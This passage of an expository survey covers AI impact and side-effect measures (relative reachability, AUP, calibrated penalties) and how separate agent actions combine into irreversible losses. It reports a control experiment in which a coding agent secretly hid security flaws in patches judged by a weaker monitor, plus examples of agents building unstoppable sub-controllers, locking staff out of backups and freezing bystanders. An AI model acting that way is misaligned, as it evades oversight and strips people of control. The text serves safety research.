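Krakovna at first concluded that the stepwise baseline was better, as she recalled on the podcast AXRP, but she later changed her mind. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains why with an example. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Closing it would also be a kind of offsetting, but one that people want. Krakovna and her colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start and writing the task reward so that the agent has no reason to undo its own success. Here, for example,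 the agent could earn a reward in every state where the vase is intact.

This leaves the designer with more to specify, and Krakovna told AXRP that she did not know how to cover all the good consequences of a task, such as what patients go on to do after an agent finds a cure. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that an agent whose effects are compared with a distant starting state might try to reverse changes it made long ago, after other people or agents have made decisions that rely on them.

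The future-tasks method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same environment. Besides its task reward, the agent earns an auxiliary reward for its ability to complete a hypothetical next task, averaged over many possible goal states. This auxiliary reward alone would again give the agent a reason to take away the sushi, since some future tasks involve sushi. So the method adds an imaginary reference agent that starts from the inaction baseline, and the real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal.

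In a deterministic world, where each action has one possible outcome, the agent then earns γ^max(n, n′) for a goal n steps from its own state and n′ steps from the reference agent's. If γ = 0.9 and n′ = 5, an agent two steps away still has to wait for the reference agent and earns 0.9⁵, or 0.59. An agent eight steps away earns 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The difference of 0.16 is exactly what relative reachability would count for this state.

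The paper also formally defines an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero. In a deterministic world, the reference agent removes this incentive, because the auxiliary reward becomes γ^max(n, n′), which is never larger than the γ^n′ an agent earns by following the baseline policy.

The argument does not carry over to worlds with chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will knock over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the visitor is about to knock it over, and otherwise should not break the vase itself. To do this, it would need to compare its actions with what would actually have happened, rather than with an average over both cases. The paper suggests fixing the random numbers in advance, but this is possible only in a simulation.

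Even the meaning of "doing nothing" is often unclear. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes, so a penalty relative to inaction would not count coffee spilled on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If an online shop had not run its refund agent, a clerk might have handled the claim or the customer might have given up. With several agents, the baseline also depends on which ones are assumed to be idle.

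### The cost of computing reachability

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A shop with 20 orders, each either open or closed, has about a million states and 1.1 trillion pairs, and including customers, emails or payments would add more. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the exact measure was impractical beyond gridworlds, and suggested using a selection of representative states.

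The 2020 experiments used a small neural network to estimate how well the agent could reach different goals. The exact method ran out of memory in the hardest world, which had three boxes to push and three coins to collect. The agent using the network caused about one side effect per episode there, while an agent with no auxiliary reward and an agent with an auxiliary reward only for being able to return to the starting state each caused three. In the sushi world, the agent using the network interfered in about 5% of episodes, while the agent using the exact method never did.

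In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used only one auxiliary goal. They tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. On the four tasks, the AUP agent caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as an agent with the same learning algorithm but no penalty. The AUP agent earned less task reward than the other agent on one task and as much or more on the other three.

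Penalizing any difference from the starting state is cruder than AUP, but it left fewer side effects on two of the tasks. Cells did not appear on their own in those tasks, so the agent caused nearly every change. On the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward. The case for AUP is therefore clearest in environments that change by themselves, as shared software does. But the shortcut makes AUP much less useful as a measurement, because an operator can't tell from a change in the value of one arbitrary goal which states are out of reach.

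### Calibrating the penalty

When Turner and colleagues raised the weight on the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving entirely. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to set the weight while the agent works. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give a proposed action a numerical score. For each action a, the method adds up how much each overseer's score qᵢ differs from its score for a cautious default action a₀:

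Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λ × Δ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. The method then measures a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adds η × (ℓ − α) to the weight λ, where α is the loss rate that the operator will tolerate and η is a step size. The weight therefore rises after a harmful action and slowly falls after harmless ones.

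If the default action never causes a loss and every other action has a nonzero Δ, the average loss over T actions is at most α + (K + 1)/T, where K is the distance, in step sizes, from the starting weight to one at which the agent always chooses the default. With a target α of 5% and K = 9, the average loss is at most 15% after 100 actions and 6% after 1,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model scored the patches. With a target of 5%, the method accepted a flawed patch in 5.0% of cases, and with a target of 20%, in 17.0%. Always choosing the most thorough patch let a flawed one through in 55% of cases. At the 5% target, however, the agent solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with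 12.0% if it had always submitted the most minimal patch and 29.0% without oversight.

The calibrated number is a rate of observed losses, not a probability of restoration, and the overseers in this test looked for suspicious code rather than ways to restore an earlier state. The weight also rises only after something has gone wrong, so it poorly suits irreversible effects. Overman and Bayati note that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

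### Whether a measure can be neutral about values

These measures were appealing partly because a designer might not have to tell the agent what people care about. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues against this hope with a thought experiment. A robot is hurrying across a shallow pool, and the fastest route means kicking a bucket of water into it. The physical event is always the same, but how hard it is to undo depends on what people care about. If they care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If it is the last bathwater of a widow's beloved husband, nobody can restore it.

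Making the robot always walk around the bucket does not help. Nearly every action is irreversible in some detail, so a robot that avoided everything that might matter to someone could do nothing. Naiff and Goel repeat a related example, in which an AI system's actions slightly shift the Earth's balance, which changes the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial by comparison.

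Turner replied to Armstrong that AUP is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, not to work out what a minimal effect on people would be, and that it is hardly concerned with literal reversibility. Another commenter, michaelcohen, suggested that the cost of recreating the water would account for much of the penalty. Spilling an expensive salt mixture would lower many auxiliary values because many goals depend on it, while few goals depend on the exact molecules. This reply works for the industrial bucket but not for the bathwater, which is useful for almost no goal but matters enormously to one person.

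Krakovna accepted the core of the objection, that a measure with no information about preferences can't distinguish a valuable bucket from a worthless one. She proposed putting that information in the weights. A low β lets the robot kick the bucket if it is on its way to put out a fire, and separate weights on states or auxiliary goals can protect the contents of a particular bucket. In the room with three vases, suppose vase A is an heirloom and only the four states in which it is intact have weight. Breaking A then scores 1 and breaking B scores 0.5. If the state description records only vase A, breaking B scores 0. The choice of recovery boundary affects any reversibility score in the same way.

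In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that a useful measure probably can't be free of human values, but that this might not matter much. She and Armstrong had agreed in their earlier exchange that a measure needs some information about what people value, but not a full account. Armstrong's reason was that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

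## How reversible steps combine into an irreversible result

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability for a single agent, but it can also be applied to a group because it scores the resulting state, however many agents produced it. An operator can therefore score the state the agents produce together and compare that score with the scores for the states each agent's action would have produced alone.

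### Two copies of a file

Suppose a company keeps a file in two places, A and B. Anyone can delete either copy, and anyone can rebuild a missing copy as long as the other still exists. There are four possible states: both copies exist, only A exists, only B exists, or neither exists. To save storage, one cleanup agent deletes copy A and another deletes copy B.

If one copy remains, people can still reach all four states. If none remains, nothing can bring the file back, so the only reachable state is the empty one. With both copies as the baseline and no discounting (γ = 1), relative reachability gives these scores:

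| What happens | States still reachable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone deletes copy A | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 alone deletes copy B | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Both agents delete their copies | 1 of 4 | 3/4 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, deleting either copy alone would score about 0.05, because rebuilding it takes a step, while deleting both would score 0.70.

The simplest way to calculate the interaction effect I is to subtract the separate scores from the joint one:

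I = d(1, 2) − d(1) − d(2) = 3/4 − 0 − 0 = 3/4

This formula can mislead when the separate scores are above 0. In the room with three vases, suppose two robots each break a different vase. Each breakage alone scores 0.5 and the two together score 0.75, so I would be −0.25, although neither robot affected the other's vase. The first breakage leaves half the states reachable and the second leaves half of those. When actions affect separate parts of the state in this way, and every state was reachable to begin with, the reachable shares multiply. A better definition therefore compares the joint score with the score that separate effects would produce:

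I = d(1, 2) − [1 − (1 − d(1)) × (1 − d(2))]

This gives 0 for the vases and still gives 3/4 for the copies. A negative value now means that one action protected against another. Suppose only copy A exists at first, one agent deletes it and another makes copy B. The deletion alone scores 3/4. If the copying happens first, the joint score is 0 and I is −3/4. If the deletion happens first, there is nothing left to copy, so the joint score is 3/4 and I is 0. The interaction effect of two actions can thus depend on their order.

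### Why testing pairs is not enough

With three copies and three cleanup agents, there are eight states. Deleting one or two copies scores 0, because any remaining copy can be used to rebuild the others, but deleting all three scores 7/8. An operator who tested every agent alone and every pair would find no problem.

Models of concurrent systems, in which several processes run at once, have the same structure. Aubert and Krivine (2025), in *Reversible Computations are Computations*, give an example with three events in which any two can occur together but all three cannot. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result about what agents can do, rather than what people can restore afterwards. Two agents that could not reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together if it requires several other capabilities at once, and a model that only links capabilities in pairs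 cannot represent that requirement.

Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical as the group grows. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 1,023 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. Covering only the subsets of up to three agents would take 1,350 tests for a group of twenty, and would still miss the loss of a file whose four copies are each deleted by a different agent. If the order of actions matters, each subset of two or more agents needs several tests.

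The operator can take a shortcut if adding an agent's action can never reduce the loss. They first test the whole group. If there is a loss, they leave out one agent at a time, excluding it for good if the loss remains without it. After at most n more tests, the remaining agents form a combination in which every member is necessary for the loss. The shortcut can fail if some agents make backups, because a backup can reduce the loss. It also requires a simulation or a spare copy of the environment in which to replay the actions.

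The score also depends on how the operator describes the state. Losing a file scores 3/4 if it had two copies, 7/8 if it had three and 1,023/1,024 if it had ten, although the company has lost the same file each time. If the description records only whether the file exists somewhere, the score is 1/2 however many copies there were. Interaction effects can therefore be compared only if they are measured with the same description of the state.

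### Five mechanisms in software

Separate actions can combine into a loss in at least five ways, which call for different precautions. The cases below are invented unless a source is cited.

Agents can destroy a means of recovery that they share, as the two cleanup agents did. Suppose a database agent changes the format of a customer table, relying on last night's snapshot as a backup, while a cost-saving agent deletes old snapshots. The format change is reversible as long as the snapshot exists, and the deletion alone does no harm because someone could take a new snapshot of the same data. After both actions, nobody can restore the old table.

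Later actions can also make an earlier action unsafe to undo. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent create a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then added a row to it as another user might. Deleting the table restored the database exactly to its state before the agent acted, but destroyed the row. They found a similar problem in Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. After a contributor had recorded a newer version, the usual undo command removed the contributor's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. When they added a check for later changes, the system refused to run either undo, which protected the later work but left the agent's actions in place.

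Some recovery methods have limited capacity. Suppose a document service keeps the ten most recent versions of each document, including the current one, and four agents each save the same document three times. The original is still available after nine saves, but the service deletes it at the tenth. Any three of the agents could have made all their saves without losing the original.

A means of recovery can expire even if no agent touches it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that coordinates agents working on the same live software. Before a tool changes anything, it saves to a temporary folder whatever an undo would need. The system empties that folder when the agent commits, or finalises, its session. Suppose one agent changes a setting and commits, and a second agent that should check the change spends an hour on other work first. By the time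 it checks, the people in charge no longer have the saved data, although the second agent has changed nothing.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) suggest in *Tracking State Footprints* that outside services could instead treat an agent's changes as tentative and cancel them automatically unless someone confirms them in time. A delay would then restore the earlier state, though automatic cancellation might also undo legitimate work that takes a long time to finish.

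Finally, agents can together disclose something that none of them disclosed alone. Suppose one agent publishes the average pay in each department and another publishes a staff directory. If a department has only one employee, anyone who reads both can work out that person's pay, and the company cannot make readers forget it. Labeling each call separately would mark every publication as irreversible, including these two, so the labels would not distinguish this pair from the rest.

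*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and studies it in simulated settings where no single agent holds enough information to reveal the secret. When each agent reasoned alone about what an adversary might be trying to learn, less information leaked, but the agents were noticeably worse at handling harmless requests. Agents that consulted one another before answering balanced secrecy and usefulness better.

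### Write skew in databases

Database researchers have long studied a similar problem. A transaction is a series of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Under a common setting called snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as they were when it started. The database rejects a transaction only if another one running at the same time has changed the same item. This allows write skew, in which two transactions read the same data, change different items and together break a rule that neither would have broken alone. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* lists write skew as anomaly A5B.

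*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives the example of a hospital where at least one doctor must be on call. Only Alice and Bob are on call. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call, and then one takes Alice off and the other takes Bob off. If they run one after the other, in either order, the later transaction finds only one doctor on call and stops. If they run at the same time, both find two. They change different rows, so the database accepts both changes, and nobody is on call.

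The two cleanup agents can still delete both copies even if each checks that the other copy exists before deleting its own. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) describes the same problem using two numbers, x and y, which both start at 1 and must satisfy x + y > 0. If 1 means a copy exists and 0 means it has been deleted, this condition requires at least one copy to survive.

Current databases still allow write skew. *TOKI* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, tested pairs of simultaneous writers on the PostgreSQL database, with 30 runs at each setting. Write skew occurred in every run at the two weaker settings. Only the strictest setting, "serializable", prevented it, by aborting one of the writers. This setting guarantees a result that the transactions could also have produced by running one after another in some order.

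Another database, Aurora DSQL, offers only snapshot isolation, partly because this isolation level aborts fewer transactions. According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), its developers help customers design their data so that transactions that could together break a rule must write to the same item, which avoids write skew. In the file example, if both agents had to update one shared count of the remaining copies, the database would reject one of the deletions.

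Write skew breaks a rule, but the loss is irreversible only if the rule protected a means of recovery, as it does for the copies. The hospital, by contrast, can put Bob back on call. Serializability also doesn't help if the agents never check the rule. If their instructions are simply to delete A and to delete B, the file is lost in either order. Someone has to write the rule down before the agents can check it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system for building agents with a proof that no reachable state breaks its stated rules, including those that span the work of several agents, but the proof does not cover rules that people haven't stated.

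### Undoing actions in causal order

In concurrency theory, causally consistent reversibility allows a system to undo an action once it has undone every action that depends on it. *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages* (2016) calls this the reference notion of reversibility for concurrent systems. In the SQLite case, the new row depends on the table, so a causally consistent undo removes the row before the table. Another agent's edit to an unrelated file can stay, even if it is more recent than the table.

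Researchers have extended this idea to many kinds of programs. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (2026) proves that a program that sends messages without waiting for the recipient can undo an action exactly when the dependencies between actions allow it. *Transition Systems from Causal Reversible Bundle Event Structures* (2026) uses a more abstract model of events, in which a cause cannot be undone while its effect is still present.

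For scoring, causal order gives a rough idea of how much work an undo involves, since everything that depends on the action must be undone first. But the theory assumes that each step can be undone. *Enabling Replications and Contexts in Reversible Concurrent Calculus* (2021) lists this assumption, known as the Loop Lemma, among the four basic properties from which causal consistency follows. The file example violates it because each copy can be rebuilt only from the other, so once both are deleted, neither deletion can be undone.

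The theory also treats the new row only as a consequence of creating the table, but the person who added it may consider it later work that should be kept. An undo can therefore follow the causal order exactly and still be an unacceptable repair.

### Experiments with coding agents

To undo actions in causal order, a system has to know which actions depend on which. Mraz and colleagues argue that current agent systems often lack this information. In a typical system, a planning agent divides a job into tasks, and a program called an orchestrator assigns them to worker agents. The orchestrator records which task follows which, but not what information each task reads or writes. Mraz and colleagues call this information the task's state footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

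A footprint can include three scopes of state, which differ in how far anyone can observe, revert or reproduce them:

| Scope | Examples | Who can observe it | Can it be reverted? | Can it be reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-local | The agent's context and unsaved files | Only that agent | Yes, with a sandbox or snapshot | The files, but not the context |
| Orchestrator | The plan and the status of each task | The orchestrator | Yes | Yes, from its logs |
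| External | Code repositories, databases, web services | Everyone with access | If the change is still staged; otherwise only through compensation | Only if repeating the operation has no further effect |

A staged change is prepared but not yet in force. The three scopes matter for groups because one task can touch them all. Restoring the agent's files to their state at noon and the database to its state at 11 a.m. could leave a combination that never existed, so a full undo has to return every system to the same point in the task.

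Mraz and colleagues tested how untracked dependencies affect four coding tasks based on real problem reports from software projects. In three tasks, the agents had to fix a pattern-matching bug, a mathematical error and a fault in merging media objects. In the fourth, they had to remove an outdated argument from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Existing tests checked the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as planner and worker in different combinations, and the planner could not change its plan during a run. Each figure is an average over five runs.

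The experimenters compared four execution orders:

- Sequential: one task at a time.
- Uncoordinated: many tasks at once, with the planned order relaxed to save time.
- Task-ordered: parallel work that follows the planned order of tasks.
- Conflict-ordered: parallel work that also respects data dependencies and keeps conflicting tasks apart.

The study counted four kinds of anomaly. An agent could fail on its own input, read another agent's unfinished output, rely on something an earlier task had changed, or overwrite another agent's work. Reading unfinished output and relying on changed information became more common as more tasks ran in parallel. Opus's plans had fewer steps and anomalies than Haiku's.

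The pattern-matching bug came with a diagnosis and a list of files to change. Later agents repaired earlier faults even when nobody coordinated the work. Without coordination, the work finished up to 2.4 times as fast and cost about 26% less. For the mathematical error and the media fault, every planner produced a defective plan, so no execution order could fix the result.

The Django task allows the clearest comparison because the experimenters supplied the plan. The plan succeeded without errors when run sequentially. The task-ordered version took about 40% less time, but agents overwrote each other's work, relied on outdated information and occasionally failed outright. The experimenters then gave the failed plan back to the planner so that it could find the missing dependencies. The repaired, conflict-ordered plan succeeded with both models and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential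 one.

These experiments show untracked dependencies but not permanent loss. Earlier versions of the code remained available, and in the easiest task the agents corrected the faults themselves. Four tasks with five runs each are also weak evidence of how often such faults occur elsewhere. Still, an operator who doesn't know which tasks used a faulty change can't undo its consequences selectively. Mraz and colleagues propose, but have not built, an orchestrator that, given complete footprints, could undo a failed task and the tasks that read its output while leaving the rest alone.

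### Scoring each step against the true state

One reply to the file example is that a scorer could look at the actual joint state before each action and compare acting with doing nothing, so nobody would need to test combinations in advance. Deleting copy A scores 0 because copy B exists. When the second agent proposes to delete copy B, doing nothing leaves one copy and deleting it leaves none, so the deletion scores 3/4 and the scorer can stop it. The scorer would stop the third deletion in the three-copy case just as easily.

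This reply is correct if the scorer has access to the whole state and the actions happen one at a time. A scorer that has access only to copy B's folder, and treats copy A as still existing, gives the second deletion a 0. A scorer that rates both proposals before either agent acts also gives it a 0, which is another case of write skew.

Language models make such timing problems more likely because they are slow compared with the tools they use. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes while a tool call takes milliseconds. Other agents can change the shared state many times after an agent last reads it and before that agent acts.

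A system could prevent this by locking everything an agent has read until its task is complete, but that is slow. In tests by Lyu and colleagues on ten jobs with conflicting agents, locking made the work only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial. To detect a loss of reachability, however, the system only needs to lock the state while it scores and carries out one call, not while an agent is choosing a call. The system would then score the second cleanup agent's call against the state at that moment, even if the agent had chosen the call much earlier. This works only if every change passes through the same scorer, including changes by people and by other companies' agents.

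Step-by-step scoring also fails to register when a means of recovery expires, because no action takes place then. It gives little warning either, since with three copies the deletions score 0, 0 and 7/8, and an operator would not see from the scores that the second deletion had removed the last spare. The last agent to act receives the whole 7/8, which would be a poor way to divide responsibility.

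### Tracking what each undo needs

A system could keep a register of what each possible undo relies on, instead of scoring reachable states. This example is an illustration, not a published method. When the first agent deletes copy A, the system records that restoring A requires copy B. When the second agent proposes to delete B, the system finds the entry and refers the decision to a person. With three copies, the entry would be "B or C", and the system could warn the operator as soon as only one of B and C was left.

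The register could handle several of the other cases. The database agent would list the snapshot it relies on, so the cost-saving agent could not delete it unnoticed. The document service would warn before the tenth save. For a refund, the entry would include the cancellation deadline, so someone could review the case in time. The register would not help with disclosure, because there is no undo to protect. Someone would instead have to list the facts that must stay secret and check what the published pieces reveal together.

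Lyu and colleagues have built a system with some of these features. A run without the system shows the problem they wanted to solve. Two agents worked on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run applications together. One was repairing services that used a faulty software version. The other was creating a trial copy of one of these services and read its version before the repair. The repairing agent had listed the services before the trial copy existed, so it did not repair the copy. The copy was left with the faulty version, which could not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. A single command could have corrected it, but both agents had reported success, so nobody had a reason to check.

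CoAgent assigns the agents an order at the start and tracks which objects each tool call reads and writes. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work needs correcting. If changes happen in the wrong order, it undoes the later ones and reapplies them. It holds back calls that can't be undone, such as payments and outgoing emails, until every agent earlier in the order has committed. On the ten conflicting jobs, CoAgent came within 5% of the success rate of running the agents one after another and was 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, 13% of trials succeeded.

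However, CoAgent is designed to produce a result that matches some serial order, not one that people can reverse. If two agents were instructed to delete the two copies, CoAgent would allow it. The delete tool would save the contents first, but the saved contents would also be gone once both agents had committed. A register could protect the file only if it kept its entries after the agents finished.

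A register can also be incomplete. In CoAgent, tool makers declare what each call reads and writes, but Lyu and colleagues note that one cluster command can trigger changes that its arguments do not name. Even a documented undo may have undocumented conditions. When Waghmare and Sufi undid a Git commit that had merged two branches, the files came back, but Git's record that a merge was in progress did not. They had labelled the commit as fully restorable, so a register based on that label would not have listed the lost record.

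## Choosing whose ability to restore counts

A change that a group of agents can undo in a moment may take people days to undo, or may be impossible for them to undo. Suppose several agents reorganise a company's customer files and move the backups to an account that only the agents can open. The agents could put the old files back at once, while the staff would first have to recover the account through the hosting company. Any score for how easily the earlier state can be restored therefore depends on who is to restore it. This could be the agents together, people with the agents' help, or people alone, either after stopping the agents or while the agents continue to work.

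### Writing the restoring party into reachability

The reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues takes the best policy of one agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment. For a group, the formula can name the restoring party p and state what everyone outside it does:

R_p(x; y | σ) = max_π E[γ^N | π, σ]

As before, N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is the discount factor. π is a joint policy for the members of p, chosen from the policies they have the permissions and information to carry out. σ stands for the policies of everyone else. This extension is an illustration, not a published measure.

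Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a measure similar to R_p, a person's capability to attain a goal. This capability is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is γ times the expected capability in the next state, or 0 if there is no next state. The expectation depends on how this person acts when pursuing the goal, how other people act, and what the AI system does. If the goal is to return to the earlier state, the capability is a discounted probability of restoration. It differs from R_p mainly in using a model of what the person would actually do instead of the best possible policy. If a clerk knows only a slow way to restore a file, the capability is calculated for the slow way. This is probably the better forecast, but it requires a model of the clerk.

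A group needs both permission and information to restore a system, and it may lack either. *I Would If I Could* (2026) presents a logic for reasoning about what a named group can achieve when someone changes its members' rights to act. In one example, two robots want to reach a room in a single step. They can do so only if one gains the right to make a missing move and the other learns whether to go left or right. Similarly, staff may have the password to the backups but not know which backup is clean.

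### One state, five scores

Suppose γ is 0.9, the agents can restore the old customer files in one step, and people working alone need five. If the agents obey orders, people can get the files restored in two steps, one to give the order and one for the agents to carry it out.

| Who restores | What the agents do | Steps | Reachability of the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Restore the files | 1 | 0.90 |
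| People | Obey orders | 2 | 0.81 |
| People | Nothing, because people have stopped them | 5 | 0.59 |
| People | Continue, with a 10% chance at each step of wiping out people's progress | 5 or more | 0.50 |
| People | Continue, and overwrite the files at every fourth step | Never finished | 0 |

The third figure assumes that the agents have already stopped. If stopping them takes an extra step, the score is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, which is still slightly better than working alongside agents that interfere 10% of the time. If they interfered only 1% of the time, working alongside them would score 0.58, and stopping them first would not be worth the extra step.

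The relevant figure is 0.59 if the agents are unavailable, for example because of an outage at the company that runs the model, or if people no longer trust them. Staff often want to undo a change because the agents made a mistake or an attacker took control of them, and they would then be unlikely to let the same agents do the restoring. The 0.90 is also based on the agents' best policy for restoring the files, whether or not they would follow it. An operator who expects to depend on the agents' obedience should look at the 0.81 and test whether they do obey.

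People who stop the agents also have to stop any other agents those agents have started. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models an agent that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line with its own controlling agent. It can build a controller that stops when it receives a signal or one that keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. One version of the main agent is indifferent to building the unstoppable type, while a version with a different design avoids it. If the first version had built an unstoppable controller, and people stopped only the main agent, their situation would still match one of the last two rows of the table.

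The choice of party can also determine whether there is an interaction effect. Suppose staff can open the backups with either a password or a recovery code. One agent changes the password and another replaces the code. Each change alone leaves the staff a way in, but together they lock the staff out. If nobody else can let them in, the joint loss for the staff is complete, although each separate loss is 0. The agents know both new secrets, so for them all three losses are 0.

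### Rewarding an agent for what others can still do

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure the acting agent's own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for the future welfare and agency of others. In one of their tests, agents need a key to open a mail room, and an agent that has fetched a package must leave the key in one of three places. Two of the five other agents can enter the nearest place, four the next, and all five the farthest. The acting agent can enter all three, so it would lose nothing itself by leaving the key in the nearest. It left the key there when it gave the others little weight, and carried it to the second place and then the third as that weight increased.

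In the basic method, the agent acts first, and others act after it has finished. At each step it receives its own task reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α₁. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

where each V is one possible account of how much reward others can expect to collect from s′, P(V) is the probability of that account, and α₂ is the caring coefficient for others. The accounts can belong to different agents with different abilities. If V(s′) is the average of γ^N for people returning from s′ to the earlier state, this extra reward becomes people's reachability of that state under the policies they actually follow.

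Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in small gridworlds. In one, two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory in order to make a box. With α₂ at 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not finish. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returned the key before leaving. At higher values, it also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent. The agents' total reward was highest at a medium value, because beyond that the first agent gave up at least as much reward as the second gained.

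They also let both agents act at the same time, with the second following a fixed policy. A selfish first agent scored −24 and left the second with −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by 90, so it became worthwhile once α₂ exceeded 1/90. Above α₂ = 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which changed the first agent's score from −25 to −33 and the second's from −33 to −25.

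These demonstrations use tiny worlds without chance events, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not explain how to obtain realistic estimates of V. Their method can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because it counts the agent's effects on others only at the end. This second problem does not arise when scoring a joint action that is already finished, but scoring still requires estimates of V, and therefore knowledge of what the staff can do.

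### When helping one person limits another

An assistant that helps one person may leave someone else with fewer options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* with three simulated characters: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander whose interests are not part of the assistant's objective. They measured each person's empowerment, which is how much information the person's actions carry about where that person will be a few steps later. Empowerment is 2 bits if four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, and 0 if all four lead to the same square.

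The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant moved at random. The test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when one of them arrives, that person's goal moves. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

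| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants, but the differences in the last two rows are much larger than chance would explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it predicts the user's options, so it has less reason to stop those movements.

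They then examined layouts with especially large losses and found a different mechanism for each set of assistant abilities. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it, though not in every training run. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, since the user never needed to go there. The strongest assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near.

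The trapped bystander shows how much the baseline matters. Leaving the box in place counts as a loss because a random assistant sometimes moves it out of the way by luck. It would not count as a loss if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing. The percentages also depend on how the layouts were made. The generator was designed to start the user in places where boxes could trap it, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in offices. When Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment in a given state, they let everyone else, including the assistant, move at random, so σ in the notation above was random movement. The estimate therefore describes the positions the assistant had brought about, but not how well the bystander would do against the assistant's actual policy.

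Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss such losses, because a state may remain reachable through other agents' actions when the bystander's own actions no longer matter. Naming the bystander as the restoring party helps, because R_p then falls if the bystander cannot get through and nobody else will restore the old state. Empowerment is a poor substitute for R_p, because people can have a lot of influence without being able to get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a system can be rewired so that every attempt produces the wrong outcome without changing how much the outcomes reveal about the person's goal. For example, if four buttons each restore a different backup and someone swaps the wiring, each button still has a distinct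 result, but a person who trusts the labels gets the wrong backup every time. In the paper's simulations of random environments, measures of influence and goal attainment were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

### Averaging over people

An average over people can stay the same while one person's position gets much worse. Suppose a user and a bystander each had a reachability of 0.6 for the state they might want to restore. If an assistant's work raises the user's to 0.9 and lowers the bystander's to 0.3, the average is still 0.6.

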